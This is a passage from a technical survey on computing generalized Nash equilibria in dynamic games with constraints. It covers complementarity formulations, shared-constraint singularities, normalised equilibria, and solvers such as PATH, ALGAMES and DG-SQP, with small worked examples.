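| multipliers $\lambda^i$ of each player | $0$ and $\infty$ | $-C^i(x,u)$ |

The first three rows are the equations of the unconstrained game. Their unknowns have no bounds, so the equations can be paired with them in any order. In the last row, each multiplier must be paired with its own constraint, so that $\lambda^i_j > 0$ requires $C^i_j = 0$, while $\lambda^i_j = 0$ requires only $C^i_j \le 0$. Simple limits on a control need no multiplier because one can enter them directly as bounds on that control, as in the example with the push.

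In Fridovich-Keil's running example, a lane-change game, each car has its own dynamics and actuator limits, and the two cars share a minimum-distance constraint. Fridovich-Keil describes a solution of such an MCP as a GNE. That is too strong unless every player's cost and constraints are convex in that player's own variables, as *On the Solution of the KKT Conditions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dreves, Facchinei and colleagues, 2010) assumes. Fridovich-Keil points out that the minimum distance makes the feasible set nonconvex, so a solution still has to pass the curvature check for each player, with the binding inequalities added to the dynamics as constraints.

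### The number of possible active sets

If one knew which inequalities bind, the MCP would reduce to a system of equations, with $C_j = 0$ for each binding constraint and $\lambda_j = 0$ for each of the others. One can guess the active set, solve the equations and check the signs of the remaining $C_j$ and $\lambda_j$, but with $m$ inequalities there are $2^m$ possible guesses.

Suppose that in the two-step pushing game player 2 may push by at most $1/2$ at each step, where it would like to push by $3/5$. There are two limits and so four possible active sets:

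| Binding limits | End point $x_2$ | Player 2's pushes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $2/5$ | $3/5,\ 3/5$ | both pushes too large |
| first step | $3/8$ | $1/2,\ 5/8$ | second push too large |
| second step | $3/8$ | $5/8,\ 1/2$ | first push too large |
| both steps | $1/3$ | $1/2,\ 1/2$ | passes, with both multipliers $1/6$ |

Only the last guess works. When a limit binds at one step, player 2 pushes harder at the other, so the limits at both steps have to be checked together.

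Trying every guess soon becomes impossible. Two cars that each choose acceleration and steering over 20 steps have 80 controls between them. If each control has an upper and a lower limit, it can be at either limit or in between. A minimum distance between the cars at each step adds 20 constraints, each either active or inactive. That makes $3^{80} \times 2^{20}$ combinations, or about $10^{44}$.

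The number of possible active sets does not by itself make a problem hard. A single player with a convex quadratic cost faces just as many, and standard optimisers still find the right one quickly because they can measure progress by the player's cost. In a game, a change of active set that helps one player may hurt another. MCP solvers therefore need another way to choose which active set to try next, or a way to approach the right one gradually.

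### Linear-quadratic games as linear complementarity problems

With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and affine constraints, all the equations in the MCP are linear. For any given multipliers $\lambda$, one can then solve for the states, controls and costates, and all of them come out as affine functions of $\lambda$. Substituting these into the constraints leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, called a linear complementarity problem (LCP):

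$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \mathsf{M}\lambda + q \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top(\mathsf{M}\lambda + q) = 0.$$

In the pushing game with the limit $u^2_k \le b$ at both steps, player 1's pushes are $-x_2$ and player 2's are $1 - x_2 - \lambda_k$. Adding them up gives $x_2 = (2 - \lambda_0 - \lambda_1)/5$. The room left under the limits, $b - u^2_k$, is then

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4/5 & -1/5 \\ -1/5 & 4/5 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda_0\\ \lambda_1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} b - 3/5\\ b - 3/5\end{bmatrix}.$$

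The ten equations and two inequalities reduce to two conditions in two unknowns. For $b = 1/2$, the solution is $\lambda_0 = \lambda_1 = 1/6$, as in the table. Because the matrix is positive definite, there is exactly one solution for every $b$. For a general matrix $\mathsf{M}$, an LCP may have no solution or many, and solving it is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. If $\mathsf{M}$ is positive semidefinite, the LCP can be solved in polynomial time.

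Mohapatra and Reddy carry out this reduction for any finite horizon, with constraints that may involve the state and all players' controls at each step. They assume that the joint feasible set is nonempty and bounded, that the constraint matrices have full rank, and that every $R^i$ and every curvature weight $Y^i_k$ is positive definite. Under these assumptions, the solutions of the joint conditions are exactly the GNEs. One can check the curvature weights from the problem data before solving anything.

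The step to the LCP also requires every matrix $\Lambda_k$ in the joint Riccati recursion to be invertible, because Mohapatra and Reddy use that recursion to eliminate the states and costates. The game in which three players push a number away from zero fails this condition, so one would have to solve the full MCP for it.

Their numerical example has two senders who transmit data over 60 steps through two battery-powered relays. Each sender faces nine inequalities per step, which gives 1,080 multipliers. These inequalities limit each sender's flow, what each relay and destination can take, and how far the batteries may run down. PATH, a widely used MCP solver, computed an equilibrium in which the active set changes over time. At first, the senders limit their flow through relay 1, whose battery drains faster. They then send at their peak rates of 1.6 and 1 through relay 2, filling its capacity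 of 2.6, while the destinations' capacities of 4 and 3 hold the flows through relay 1 at 2.4 and 2. Transmission through relay 1 stops at step 21 and through relay 2 at step 48, when their batteries reach minimum charge.

*Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (Mohapatra, 2026) handles an infinite horizon with finitely many multipliers when the state converges to a point strictly inside all the constraints. From some step $K$ onwards no constraint binds, and the players follow the unconstrained equilibrium, in which the costates are a fixed linear function of the state, $\mu_k = P x_k$. This relation serves as the terminal condition for an LCP that covers only the first $K$ steps. The method also requires checking that the remaining trajectory stays strictly inside the constraints. Each player's problem must meet the usual conditions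 for infinite-horizon control, including positive semidefinite $Q^i$, and the unconstrained equations must have the right number of stable solutions.

If all these checks succeed, the result is a GNE of the infinite game. Nobody knows a suitable $K$ in advance, so Mohapatra suggests increasing it until the conditions hold. A $K$ that passes can still miss equilibria, so success does not show that the equilibrium found is the only one. In an example with five vehicles driving in a column, with steps of 0.1 seconds, both $K = 45$ and $K = 55$ pass. The LCP for $K = 55$ has two equilibria among its solutions. In one of them, some constraint still has a positive multiplier at steps 45 and 46, so the LCP for $K = 45$, which sets all multipliers from step 45 onwards to zero, cannot produce it.

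### Why shared constraints produce families of equilibria

In the vehicle column, every vehicle's problem includes the same collision constraints, each with that vehicle's own multiplier. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, use a tiny game from the earlier literature that shows what this does. Two players divide one unit of something, such as the width of a road. Player 1 would like a whole unit and player 2 would like half:

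$$J^1 = (u^1 - 1)^2, \qquad J^2 = (u^2 - \tfrac12)^2, \qquad u^1 + u^2 \le 1.$$

The players cannot both have what they want, since $1 + \tfrac12 > 1$. If player 2 takes $1/4$, player 1's best response is to take the remaining $3/4$, and player 2 then cannot take more than $1/4$. By the same reasoning, every split with $u^1$ between $1/2$ and $1$ and $u^2 = 1 - u^1$ is a GNE. A split with $u^1 < 1/2$ is not, because player 2 would have more than it wants and would reduce its share.

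Give each player its own multiplier on the shared limit. When the limit binds for both, the joint conditions are

$$2(u^1 - 1) + \lambda^1 = 0, \quad 2(u^2 - \tfrac12) + \lambda^2 = 0, \quad u^1 + u^2 = 1, \quad u^1 + u^2 = 1.$$

The limit appears twice, once in each player's conditions. In the unknowns $(u^1, u^2, \lambda^1, \lambda^2)$, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

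Two identical rows make it singular. It maps the direction $(1, -1, -2, 2)$ to zero, and moving in that direction shifts some of the road from player 2 to player 1 while the multipliers adjust to keep both players' conditions satisfied. The solutions are

$$u^2 = 1 - u^1, \qquad \lambda^1 = 2(1 - u^1), \qquad \lambda^2 = 2u^1 - 1, \qquad \tfrac12 \le u^1 \le 1.$$

Dreves (2011), in *Globally Convergent Algorithms for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, calls the problem an inherent singularity that arises as soon as two or more players share a constraint. If $M$ players share a constraint that binds with positive multipliers, its gradient appears in $M$ rows, of which $M - 1$ are copies, and each further binding constraint adds another $M - 1$ copies. Two cars that are at their minimum distance at three time steps therefore have three redundant rows, and typically a three-dimensional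 family of equilibria nearby. Newton's method relies on an invertible Jacobian for its fast final convergence, so Dreves and colleagues warn against expecting such convergence in many standard cases.

The singularity disappears if only one player is responsible for the limit. If player 2 alone has to respect $u^1 + u^2 \le 1$, the only equilibrium is that player 1 takes its whole unit and player 2 gets nothing. If player 1 alone is responsible, each takes half. These two outcomes are the ends of the family, and they are also the Stackelberg outcomes with player 1 and player 2 as the leader, respectively. A traffic rule that the rear car must keep its distance assigns responsibility in this way.

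### Normalised equilibria

The usual remedy is to give all players the same multiplier on each shared constraint. In the example, the unknowns are then $u^1$, $u^2$ and a single $\lambda$, and the limit appears once:

$$2(u^1 - 1) + \lambda = 0, \qquad 2(u^2 - \tfrac12) + \lambda = 0, \qquad u^1 + u^2 = 1.$$

The Jacobian of this system has determinant $-4$, and the only solution is $u^1 = 3/4$, $u^2 = 1/4$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. This is the normalised equilibrium, which is a GNE because it is a member of the family.

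Harwood and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players*, use a definition without multipliers. A feasible $u^*$ is a normalised equilibrium if it minimises

$$\sum_i J^i(u^i, u^{-i*})$$

over every $u$ that satisfies the shared constraints. All players may change their choices together, but each player's cost counts its own change as if the rivals had stayed put. A change by one player alone is a special case, and it leaves the other terms of the sum as they were. It therefore cannot lower that player's cost, which proves that every normalised equilibrium is a GNE. The converse is false. At the split $(1, 0)$ the sum is $1/4$, and moving both players to $(3/4, 1/4)$ lowers it to $1/8$, although neither player can gain alone.

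The concept goes back to Rosen's *Existence and uniqueness of equilibrium points for concave n-person games* (1965). The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the joint feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and each player's cost is continuous and convex in that player's own choice. The two walkers had no equilibrium on an endless path, because walker 1 wanted to be level with walker 2 and walker 2 wanted to be a metre ahead. On a path ten metres long, they have an equilibrium in which both stand at the far end, since walker 1 is level with walker 2 and walker 2 cannot go any further.

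For uniqueness Rosen needs more. Choose a positive weight $r_i$ for each player and stack the weighted gradients into one vector,

$$g(u) = \big(r_1 \nabla_{u^1} J^1(u), \dots, r_M \nabla_{u^M} J^M(u)\big).$$

If the costs and constraints are differentiable and the constraints are regular, a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of weights. It is unique for the given weights if

$$(u - v)^\top \big(g(u) - g(v)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for all feasible } u \ne v.$$

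It suffices that the symmetric part of the Jacobian of $g$ is positive definite throughout the feasible set. For the walkers with equal weights, the symmetric part has ones on the diagonal and $-(1+c)/2$ elsewhere, so the condition holds for $-3 < c < 1$. It fails at $c = 1$, where the walkers can have a whole family of equilibria. Convexity of each player's own problem therefore does not guarantee uniqueness, although it is enough for existence on a bounded set. The road-sharing game easily satisfies the condition but has infinitely many GNEs. Rosen's result singles out one normalised equilibrium but does not exclude the other GNEs.

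This theory does not directly cover collision avoidance between cars, because the set of joint plans that keep two cars apart is not convex. Averaging a plan that passes on the left with one that passes on the right can produce a collision. A common multiplier still removes the duplicate rows, but it does not guarantee that a solution exists or is unique.

### What a common multiplier assumes about the players

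Equal multipliers mean that both players would gain equally from a little more road, with each gain measured in the units of that player's cost. The definition of a Nash equilibrium involves no such comparison. Multiplying player 1's cost by 10 changes neither its preferences nor the set of GNEs, but this change of units alone gives player 1 more of the road, moving the normalised equilibrium from $(0.75, 0.25)$ to about $(0.955, 0.045)$.

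In some settings the comparison has a natural meaning. Suppose that an authority charges both players a price of $1/2$ per unit of road. Player 1 then minimises $(u^1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 u^1$ and chooses $3/4$, and player 2 minimises $(u^2 - \tfrac12)^2 + \tfrac12 u^2$ and chooses $1/4$. The common multiplier is the uniform price at which the players respect the limit without being required to. This is a sensible model for firms that share a pollution quota and measure costs in money. Two racing drivers face no such price, and Pustilnik and Borrelli see no good reason to prefer the normalised equilibrium there.

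Requiring a common multiplier is still useful in practice. When several equilibria exist, players who each compute their own may pick different ones. If player 1 follows its part of $(1, 0)$ and player 2 follows its part of $(1/2, 1/2)$, they claim 1.5 units in total, which on a road means a collision. Players avoid this if they all use the same rule to select an equilibrium, and a common multiplier is an easy rule to program. It works only if all players also use the same cost functions in the same units, which a robot cannot assume about a human driver.

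### Reaching the other equilibria

Rosen's definition already allowed unequal multipliers, because it requires only that each player's multipliers equal a common vector divided by that player's weight $r_i$. Pustilnik and Borrelli extend this by giving each player a separate weight for each shared constraint. They keep one common multiplier $\lambda_j$ per constraint and set player $i$'s multiplier to $\alpha^i_j \lambda_j$ with $\alpha^i_j > 0$. The system has the same size as with a common multiplier, so the same solvers apply. In convex games every solution is a GNE, because the products $\alpha^i_j\lambda_j$ are valid multipliers in each player's own KKT conditions.

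In the road-sharing game there is only one constraint, and only the relative weight $\alpha = \alpha^1/(\alpha^1 + \alpha^2)$ matters:

$$u^1 = 1 - \tfrac12\alpha, \qquad u^2 = \tfrac12\alpha, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Equal weights give $\alpha = 1/2$ and the normalised equilibrium. A small weight for player 1 reduces the limit's effect on that player, so Pustilnik and Borrelli interpret small weights as aggressiveness. Every split strictly inside the family corresponds to some $\alpha$. The endpoints, $(1,0)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, can only be approached, because one player's multiplier is zero there while the other's is positive, which positive weights cannot produce.

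To choose among the equilibria, Pustilnik and Borrelli propose an outer optimisation over the weights, for example to minimise the sum of the players' costs. In the road-sharing game this sum is $\tfrac14(2\alpha^2 - 2\alpha + 1)$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 1/2$. The criterion therefore selects the normalised equilibrium $(3/4, 1/4)$, where the total cost is $1/8$. Because of an algebraic slip, they instead arrive at $(1/2, 1/2)$, where the total cost is $1/4$.

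Pustilnik and Borrelli also state that the MCP with a separate multiplier for each player yields the normalised solution. This is wrong as a statement about the MCP's solutions, because the formulas for $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ above satisfy the MCP for every $u^1$ between $1/2$ and $1$. That agrees with their theorem that the KKT conditions characterise all GNEs. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that many numerical solvers tend towards the normalised solution in practice, which is easier to defend. Suppose that a solver starts with both players at their ideal points, $(1, 1/2)$, and both multipliers at zero, and that it moves to the nearest solution of the four equations, counting distance in the multipliers too. It then reaches exactly $(3/4, 1/4)$. If it starts with $\lambda^2 = 1$ instead, it reaches $(0.95, 0.05)$. The bias comes from starting all players' multipliers at the same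 value, so it does not guarantee which equilibrium a solver will return.

Pustilnik and Borrelli also tried the weights on a simulated race between two identical cars, each trying to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. One car starts in front but is slower. They varied a single weight, applied to one car's multipliers on all the collision constraints. On a straight track, the trajectories changed smoothly with the weight, until the car that had held its line was the one that swerved. On a bend, the solution jumped at a weight of about 10, because the other car now cut into the corner first. Each time step has its own collision constraint, so varying a single weight gives only a one-parameter family of the possible equilibria. The claim that every weight gives a valid GNE is also too strong here, because the dynamics and the collision constraints are not convex, so a solution that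 satisfies the first-order conditions is only a candidate.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions are binary, such as whether a car goes first through a gap or waits. Such a decision can be encoded for an MCP solver as a continuous variable $v$ between 0 and 1 with the constraint $v(1 - v) = 0$, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Harwood and Papageorgiou studied this encoding in a game where firms decide which markets to enter, subject to their own budgets and to shared limits on each market. They proved that it fails because every feasible combination of decisions satisfies the joint KKT conditions, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

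The new constraint has a multiplier $\gamma$ that can take either sign, and it adds $\gamma(1 - 2v)$ to the player's first-order condition. This term equals $\gamma$ at $v = 0$ and $-\gamma$ at $v = 1$, so some value of $\gamma$ cancels the slope of the player's cost, whatever that slope is. The first-order condition can therefore be satisfied at either value of $v$, whether or not the player has made a good choice.

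Suppose two cars each choose whether to go ($v^i = 1$) or wait ($v^i = 0$), with costs $J^i = -v^i$ and the shared constraint $v^1 + v^2 \le 1$. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one car goes. If both wait, the shared constraint is slack, so its multiplier is zero and each car's stationarity condition is $-1 + \gamma^i = 0$, which $\gamma^i = 1$ satisfies. A solver could therefore return the outcome in which both cars wait, even though either car could lower its cost by going without violating the constraint.

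Checking the curvature does not help, because the constraint permits no direction of movement and so every point passes. Every feasible combination is by definition a local equilibrium, since no player can make a small feasible change. A method for yes-or-no decisions therefore has to compare distinct alternatives.

Harwood and Papageorgiou define normalised equilibrium without multipliers. Their algorithm keeps a list of alternative joint choices. It looks for the feasible point that does best against everything on the list, then searches all feasible choices for the strongest alternative to that point. If the alternative offers no real improvement, the point is a normalised equilibrium. Otherwise the alternative joins the list and the search repeats. They ran the algorithm on 600 random market-entry games with 5 to 50 players and 10 or 20 markets. In every game it found a normalised equilibrium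 to within a small tolerance, usually in a single round. They know of no theorem that explains why all 600 games had such an equilibrium. Each round requires solving two integer programs, each with up to 1,000 binary variables in the largest games.

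## Solvers for the joint system

For a known active set, the joint conditions are a system of equations and Newton's method applies. A general solver has to find the active set while also handling nonlinear dynamics and costs. PATH and DG-SQP solve a linearised problem at each iteration and use its solution to determine which inequalities bind. ALGAMES and MixedComplementarityProblems.jl replace the inequalities with smooth terms and gradually tighten them. NashOpt rewrites the complementarity conditions as ordinary equations or, in linear-quadratic games, searches over active sets directly.

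### PATH: linearisation and pivoting

Dirkse and Ferris published PATH in 1995, and Fridovich-Keil still describes it as the dominant solver for MCPs, although it is closed-source. It accepts any MCP, so solving a game with it only requires pairing the unknowns with equations.

PATH first writes the bounds and the map $F$ as a single equation. Let $\pi(v)$ be the point within the bounds that is closest to $v$. If $v$ solves

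$$F(\pi(v)) + v - \pi(v) = 0,$$

then $y = \pi(v)$ solves the MCP. The gap $v - \pi(v)$ is zero for coordinates between their bounds, and for the others it offsets the slope $F_j$. In the last step of the pushing game with the limit $u \le 1/4$, for example, $F(u) = 2u - 1$ and the solution is $v = 3/4$. The push is $\pi(v) = 1/4$, and the gap of $1/2$ is the multiplier on the limit.

At each iteration, PATH replaces $F$ by its linear approximation at the current point but keeps the bounds unchanged. This gives a linear complementarity problem, possibly with some unbounded unknowns. PATH solves it by following a path $v(t)$ from the current point at $t = 0$ to a solution of the linearised problem at $t = 1$. Along the path, the residual of the linearised equation is $1 - t$ times its starting value. The path consists of straight pieces, each belonging to one active set. Where an unknown reaches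 or leaves a bound, the solver pivots by exchanging one column of its linear system, then continues in a new direction. The procedure is a variant of Lemke's method, the classical pivoting algorithm for such problems.

Suppose that in the two-step pushing game player 2 may push by at most 0.5 at the first step and 0.61 at the second. Without limits it would push by 0.6 at both steps, which violates only the first limit. Following the path from there amounts to lowering the first limit gradually from 0.6 to 0.5. Player 2 makes up for the weaker first push with a harder second one. When the first limit reaches 0.56, the second push reaches 0.61, and a pivot adds the second limit to the active set. Both limits then stay binding until the path ends, with multipliers of 0.13 and 0.02. Pivoting finds the right active set without trying all the combinations.

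This game is linear, so the end of the path is the equilibrium. In a nonlinear game, the end of the path solves only the linearised problem and may lie far from where the linearisation is accurate, so PATH can stop at an earlier point. Searching along the bent path has an advantage over searching along the straight line to its end, because the linearised residual falls in proportion to $t$ everywhere on the path, even where the active set changes.

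PATH allows some steps to increase the true residual. Zhu and Borrelli, who use the same scheme in their own solver, distinguish two kinds of step. In a "d-step" the solver moves the full distance without checking progress. After a set number of these, or when a step is too long, it takes an "m-step", which must reduce a merit function. The solver stores the points that pass this test as checkpoints, and if an m-step fails, it returns to a checkpoint and searches from there. Allowing temporary increases helps the solver leave regions where only tiny steps reduce the residual.

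Near a solution, the full steps converge quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. This requires the solution to be isolated and to change only slightly when the data change slightly. A shared constraint with a separate multiplier for each player usually violates this condition, because the solutions then form a family. Far from a solution, the theory requires paths that reach $t = 1$, which nobody can check in advance for a nonlinear game. Paths can fail to reach it even in a linear game. If walker 1 wants to be level with walker 2 and walker 2 wants to be a metre ahead, their two residuals always add up to $-1$. No movement can shrink both in proportion, so the path cannot leave $t = 0$.

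### ALGAMES and augmented Lagrangian methods

ALGAMES replaces each inequality by two terms in every player's Lagrangian. One is the usual multiplier term and the other is a quadratic penalty with weight $\rho_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}^i_\rho = J^i + (\mu^i)^\top D + \lambda^\top C + \tfrac12 \sum_j \rho_j C_j^2.$$

The penalty on an inequality is zero if $C_j < 0$ and $\lambda_j = 0$. Each player has its own costates $\mu^i$, but all players share $\lambda$ and $\rho$, so a converged solution satisfies the conditions for a normalised equilibrium.

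The inner loop of Le Cleac'h and colleagues holds $\lambda$ and $\rho$ fixed. It looks for a point where the gradients of all the $\mathcal{L}^i_\rho$ vanish and the dynamics hold, which is a system $G(y) = 0$ in the states, controls and costates. Each Newton step solves $\nabla G\,\delta = -G$, except that the solver leaves out some second derivatives of the constraints, which are expensive to compute. It then shortens the step by a factor $\alpha$ until

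$$\|G(y + \alpha\delta)\|_1 < (1 - \alpha\beta)\,\|G(y)\|_1,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant below one half. Unlike PATH, ALGAMES requires this decrease at every step. When the inner loop has converged, the outer loop updates the multipliers and raises the penalties:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_j + \rho_j C_j), \qquad \rho_j \leftarrow \gamma\rho_j.$$

The multiplier update follows from the stationarity condition. At the inner solution, constraint $j$ contributes $(\lambda_j + \rho_j C_j)\nabla C_j$ to each player's gradient, so $\lambda_j + \rho_j C_j$ is the multiplier that would satisfy the same condition without the penalty.

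In the road-sharing game, the inner conditions are $2(u^1 - 1) + \lambda + \rho C = 0$ and $2(u^2 - \tfrac12) + \lambda + \rho C = 0$ with $C = u^1 + u^2 - 1$. Solving them gives $C = (\tfrac12 - \lambda)/(1 + \rho)$. Le Cleac'h and colleagues use a starting penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 10$ in all their experiments, and with these values the first three rounds are:

| Round | $\rho$ | $\lambda$ before | $u^1,\ u^2$ | Overshoot $C$ | $\lambda$ after |
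|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.875, 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.761, 0.261 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.477 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.0002 | 0.4998 |

The multiplier converges to $1/2$ and the plans converge to the normalised equilibrium. A pure penalty method, which keeps $\lambda = 0$, would need $\rho = 499$ to reduce the overshoot to 0.001, and large penalties make the Newton system ill-conditioned.

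Because the multipliers are not unknowns in the Newton system, a shared constraint does not produce duplicate rows in its matrix, even if each player has its own multiplier. The multiplier updates determine which equilibrium the method reaches. Suppose that in the road-sharing game both players start with a zero multiplier and player 1's penalty is always three times player 2's. Every update adds three times as much to $\lambda^1$ as to $\lambda^2$, so the multipliers end at $3/4$ and $1/4$, and the road is split $(5/8, 3/8)$. The ratio of the penalties has the same effect as the weights of Pustilnik and Borrelli.

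Kanzow and Steck (2016), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, analyse a more general version, in which each player has its own multipliers and penalties. The method penalises some of each player's constraints and leaves the rest in the subproblem, as ALGAMES does with the dynamics. It raises a player's penalty only if that player's constraint violation and complementarity error have not fallen by a set factor since the last round. It also caps the multipliers that enter the next subproblem. The proofs rely on this cap, which ALGAMES does not have.

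Kanzow and Steck describe the limit points of the iterates using a feasibility game, in which each player ignores its cost and minimises the violation of its own penalised constraints. If the constraints left in the subproblem are regular, every limit point satisfies the KKT conditions of the feasibility game, but it may still violate the original constraints. For example, Le Cleac'h and colleagues write collision avoidance for two cars of radius $r$ at positions $p^1$ and $p^2$ as $(2r)^2 - \|p^1 - p^2\|^2 \le 0$. If the cars are at exactly the same position, the gradient of this constraint is zero, so neither car can reduce its violation to first order by moving. Failed ALGAMES runs typically ended with cars overlapping.

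Either of two conditions ensures that limit points are feasible. The first is that the game has a feasible point, the penalised constraints are convex and common to all players, and each remaining constraint is convex and involves only one player's choices. The second is that, at the limit point, each player has a direction in its own variables that reduces all its binding or violated constraints at once. Under the second condition, the limit point also satisfies the KKT conditions of the original game. These results do not require convex costs, but without convexity a KKT point may not be an equilibrium. The theory also assumes that the inner loop succeeds in every round. For ALGAMES, only the local convergence of Newton's method supports that assumption.

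These methods cannot find some equilibria. *Optimality Conditions and Constraint Qualifications for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Bueno, Haeser and Navarro Rojas, 2017) shows that the KKT residual can be bounded away from zero everywhere near a GNE, even in a game with convex costs and a convex shared constraint. This cannot happen in single-player optimisation, where every local minimum has points nearby at which suitable multipliers make the residual arbitrarily small.

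A small example shows how two players can cause it. Let the costs be $J^1 = u^1$ and $J^2 = u^2$, and let the shared constraint be $(u^1 - u^2)^2 \le 0$, so the players must stand exactly level. Neither can move alone, so every point with $u^1 = u^2$ is a GNE. The stationarity residuals are

$$1 + 2\lambda^1(u^1 - u^2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 2\lambda^2(u^1 - u^2).$$

The multipliers are nonnegative, so the first residual is at least 1 if $u^1 \ge u^2$ and the second is at least 1 if $u^1 \le u^2$. A method that stops only when the residual is small therefore cannot stop at any of these equilibria. If one writes the same constraint as $u^1 - u^2 \le 0$ and $u^2 - u^1 \le 0$, both players' KKT conditions hold at every equilibrium.

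Bueno and colleagues point out that most algorithms, not only augmented Lagrangian ones, generate sequences whose KKT residual goes to zero, so the limitation is general. They also prove that it does not arise when each player's constraints involve only that player's choices. They prove that their augmented Lagrangian method converges to a KKT point under a weaker regularity condition than Kanzow and Steck need.

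### DG-SQP: one quadratic program per iteration

Sequential quadratic programming solves a nonlinear optimisation problem by solving a series of quadratic ones. Each quadratic problem needs a symmetric matrix of second derivatives. In a game this matrix is usually not symmetric, so Zhu and Borrelli's solver, DG-SQP, replaces it with a symmetric one.

DG-SQP eliminates the states and gives all players common multipliers. Let $L$ be the matrix whose rows contain the derivatives of each player's gradient $\nabla_{u^i}\mathcal{L}^i$ with respect to all the controls. DG-SQP averages $L$ with its transpose, replaces any negative eigenvalues of the result by zero and adds a small multiple of the identity:

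$$\hat L = \operatorname{proj}_{\succeq 0}\!\Big(\frac{L + L^\top}{2}\Big) + \epsilon I.$$

It then solves one convex quadratic program for the step $p$ in all players' controls:

$$\min_p\ \tfrac12 p^\top \hat L\, p + h^\top p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C + Gp \le 0.$$

Here $h$ stacks each player's gradient of its own cost, and $G$ is the Jacobian of the constraints. The program determines which linearised constraints bind, and after a full step its multipliers $d$ become the new $\lambda$. Its optimality condition is $\hat L p + h + G^\top d = 0$, whereas a Newton step on the game would have $L$ in place of $\hat L$. As the steps shrink to zero, both conditions reduce to $h + G^\top d = 0$, the players' joint stationarity condition. Using $\hat L$ therefore changes the iterates but not the conditions a solution must satisfy. Replacing negative eigenvalues also hides negative curvature,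 so the curvature check for each player is still needed, as with any other solver.

The two walkers show what the substitution costs. Walker 2 wants to stand at $c\,u^1 + d$, and with $c = 1/2$ the matrices are

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat L = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac34 \\ -\tfrac34 & 1\end{bmatrix} \quad (\epsilon = 0).$$

Newton's method reaches the equilibrium in one step. With $\hat L$, each full step multiplies the error by $I - \hat L^{-1}L$. The eigenvalues of this matrix have magnitude 0.38, so the error falls by a constant factor at each step. This is called linear convergence, and Zhu and Borrelli prove it for DG-SQP near a local GNE. Their assumptions include smooth costs, dynamics and constraints, linearly independent gradients of the binding constraints, positive curvature for each player and a positive multiplier on every binding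 constraint. They also assume that the active set is known and constant.

The theorem also assumes that the starting matrix $\hat L$ is close to the true matrix $L$ at the equilibrium, an assumption that Zhu and Borrelli's summary leaves out. In optimisation, starting close to the solution is enough to make the approximation accurate. In a game, $\hat L$ is symmetric by construction, so its distance from an asymmetric $L$ does not vanish near the equilibrium. With $c = -2$, the walkers still have exactly one equilibrium, but the eigenvalues of $I - \hat L^{-1}L$ have size 1.73, so full steps diverge from every starting point except the equilibrium itself. Steps a quarter as long converge, and each reduces the error by about 13%. The method depends more on its safeguards for choosing the step length as the conflict between the players grows.

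The first safeguard is a merit function. The players' costs are unsuitable for this purpose, since a good step may raise one player's cost, so DG-SQP measures the violation of the optimality conditions:

$$\phi = \tfrac12 \sum_i \|\nabla_{u^i}\mathcal{L}^i\|^2 + \omega\,\|\max(0, C)\|_1.$$

If the current point violates a constraint, a large enough weight $\omega$ always makes $\phi$ decrease at the start of the step. If the point is feasible and $L$ is strongly asymmetric, $\phi$ may increase along the step, however short the step is. Zhu and Borrelli therefore mix unchecked and checked steps, as PATH does. $\phi$ also omits complementary slackness, so it can be zero at a feasible point where a slack constraint has a positive multiplier. The stopping test checks complementary slackness separately.

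The other safeguard is the regularisation weight $\epsilon$, which shortens the steps when it is large and otherwise leaves them to the quadratic model. DG-SQP starts with a chosen value of $\epsilon$ and multiplies it by a constant factor of at most 1 after each checked step. It leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged after unchecked steps, because the solver may later undo them.

### Interior-point methods

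Interior-point methods keep every inequality strictly satisfied until the end. They introduce a slack variable $w_j$ for the room left under constraint $j$ and replace complementary slackness by a relaxed version with a parameter $\tau > 0$:

$$C_j + w_j = 0, \qquad w_j \lambda_j = \tau, \qquad w_j > 0,\ \lambda_j > 0.$$

Together with the stationarity conditions and the dynamics, these form a smooth system of equations for each $\tau$, and its solutions approach those of the MCP as $\tau$ goes to zero. In the last step of the pushing game with the limit $u \le 1/4$, the relaxed conditions are $\lambda = 1 - 2u$ and $(\tfrac14 - u)\lambda = \tau$. The solution is $u = 0.119$ and $\lambda = 0.762$ for $\tau = 0.1$, $u = 0.231$ and $\lambda = 0.537$ for $\tau = 0.01$, and $u = 0.248$ and $\lambda = 0.504$ for $\tau = 0.001$. The push approaches its limit from below, and the method does not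 require guessing whether the limit binds.

MixedComplementarityProblems.jl, Fridovich-Keil's open-source solver, applies Newton's method to this system and adds $\epsilon I$ to the Jacobian in case it is singular or nearly so. It shortens each step so that no slack or multiplier moves more than a fixed fraction of the way to zero. For example, if the fraction is 0.95 and the full step would change a slack of 0.1 by $-0.2$, the solver takes at most 0.475 of the step. It uses a simple formula to compute the longest permitted step, separately for the inequality multipliers and for all other variables. It applies no other test, so it accepts steps that increase the residual.

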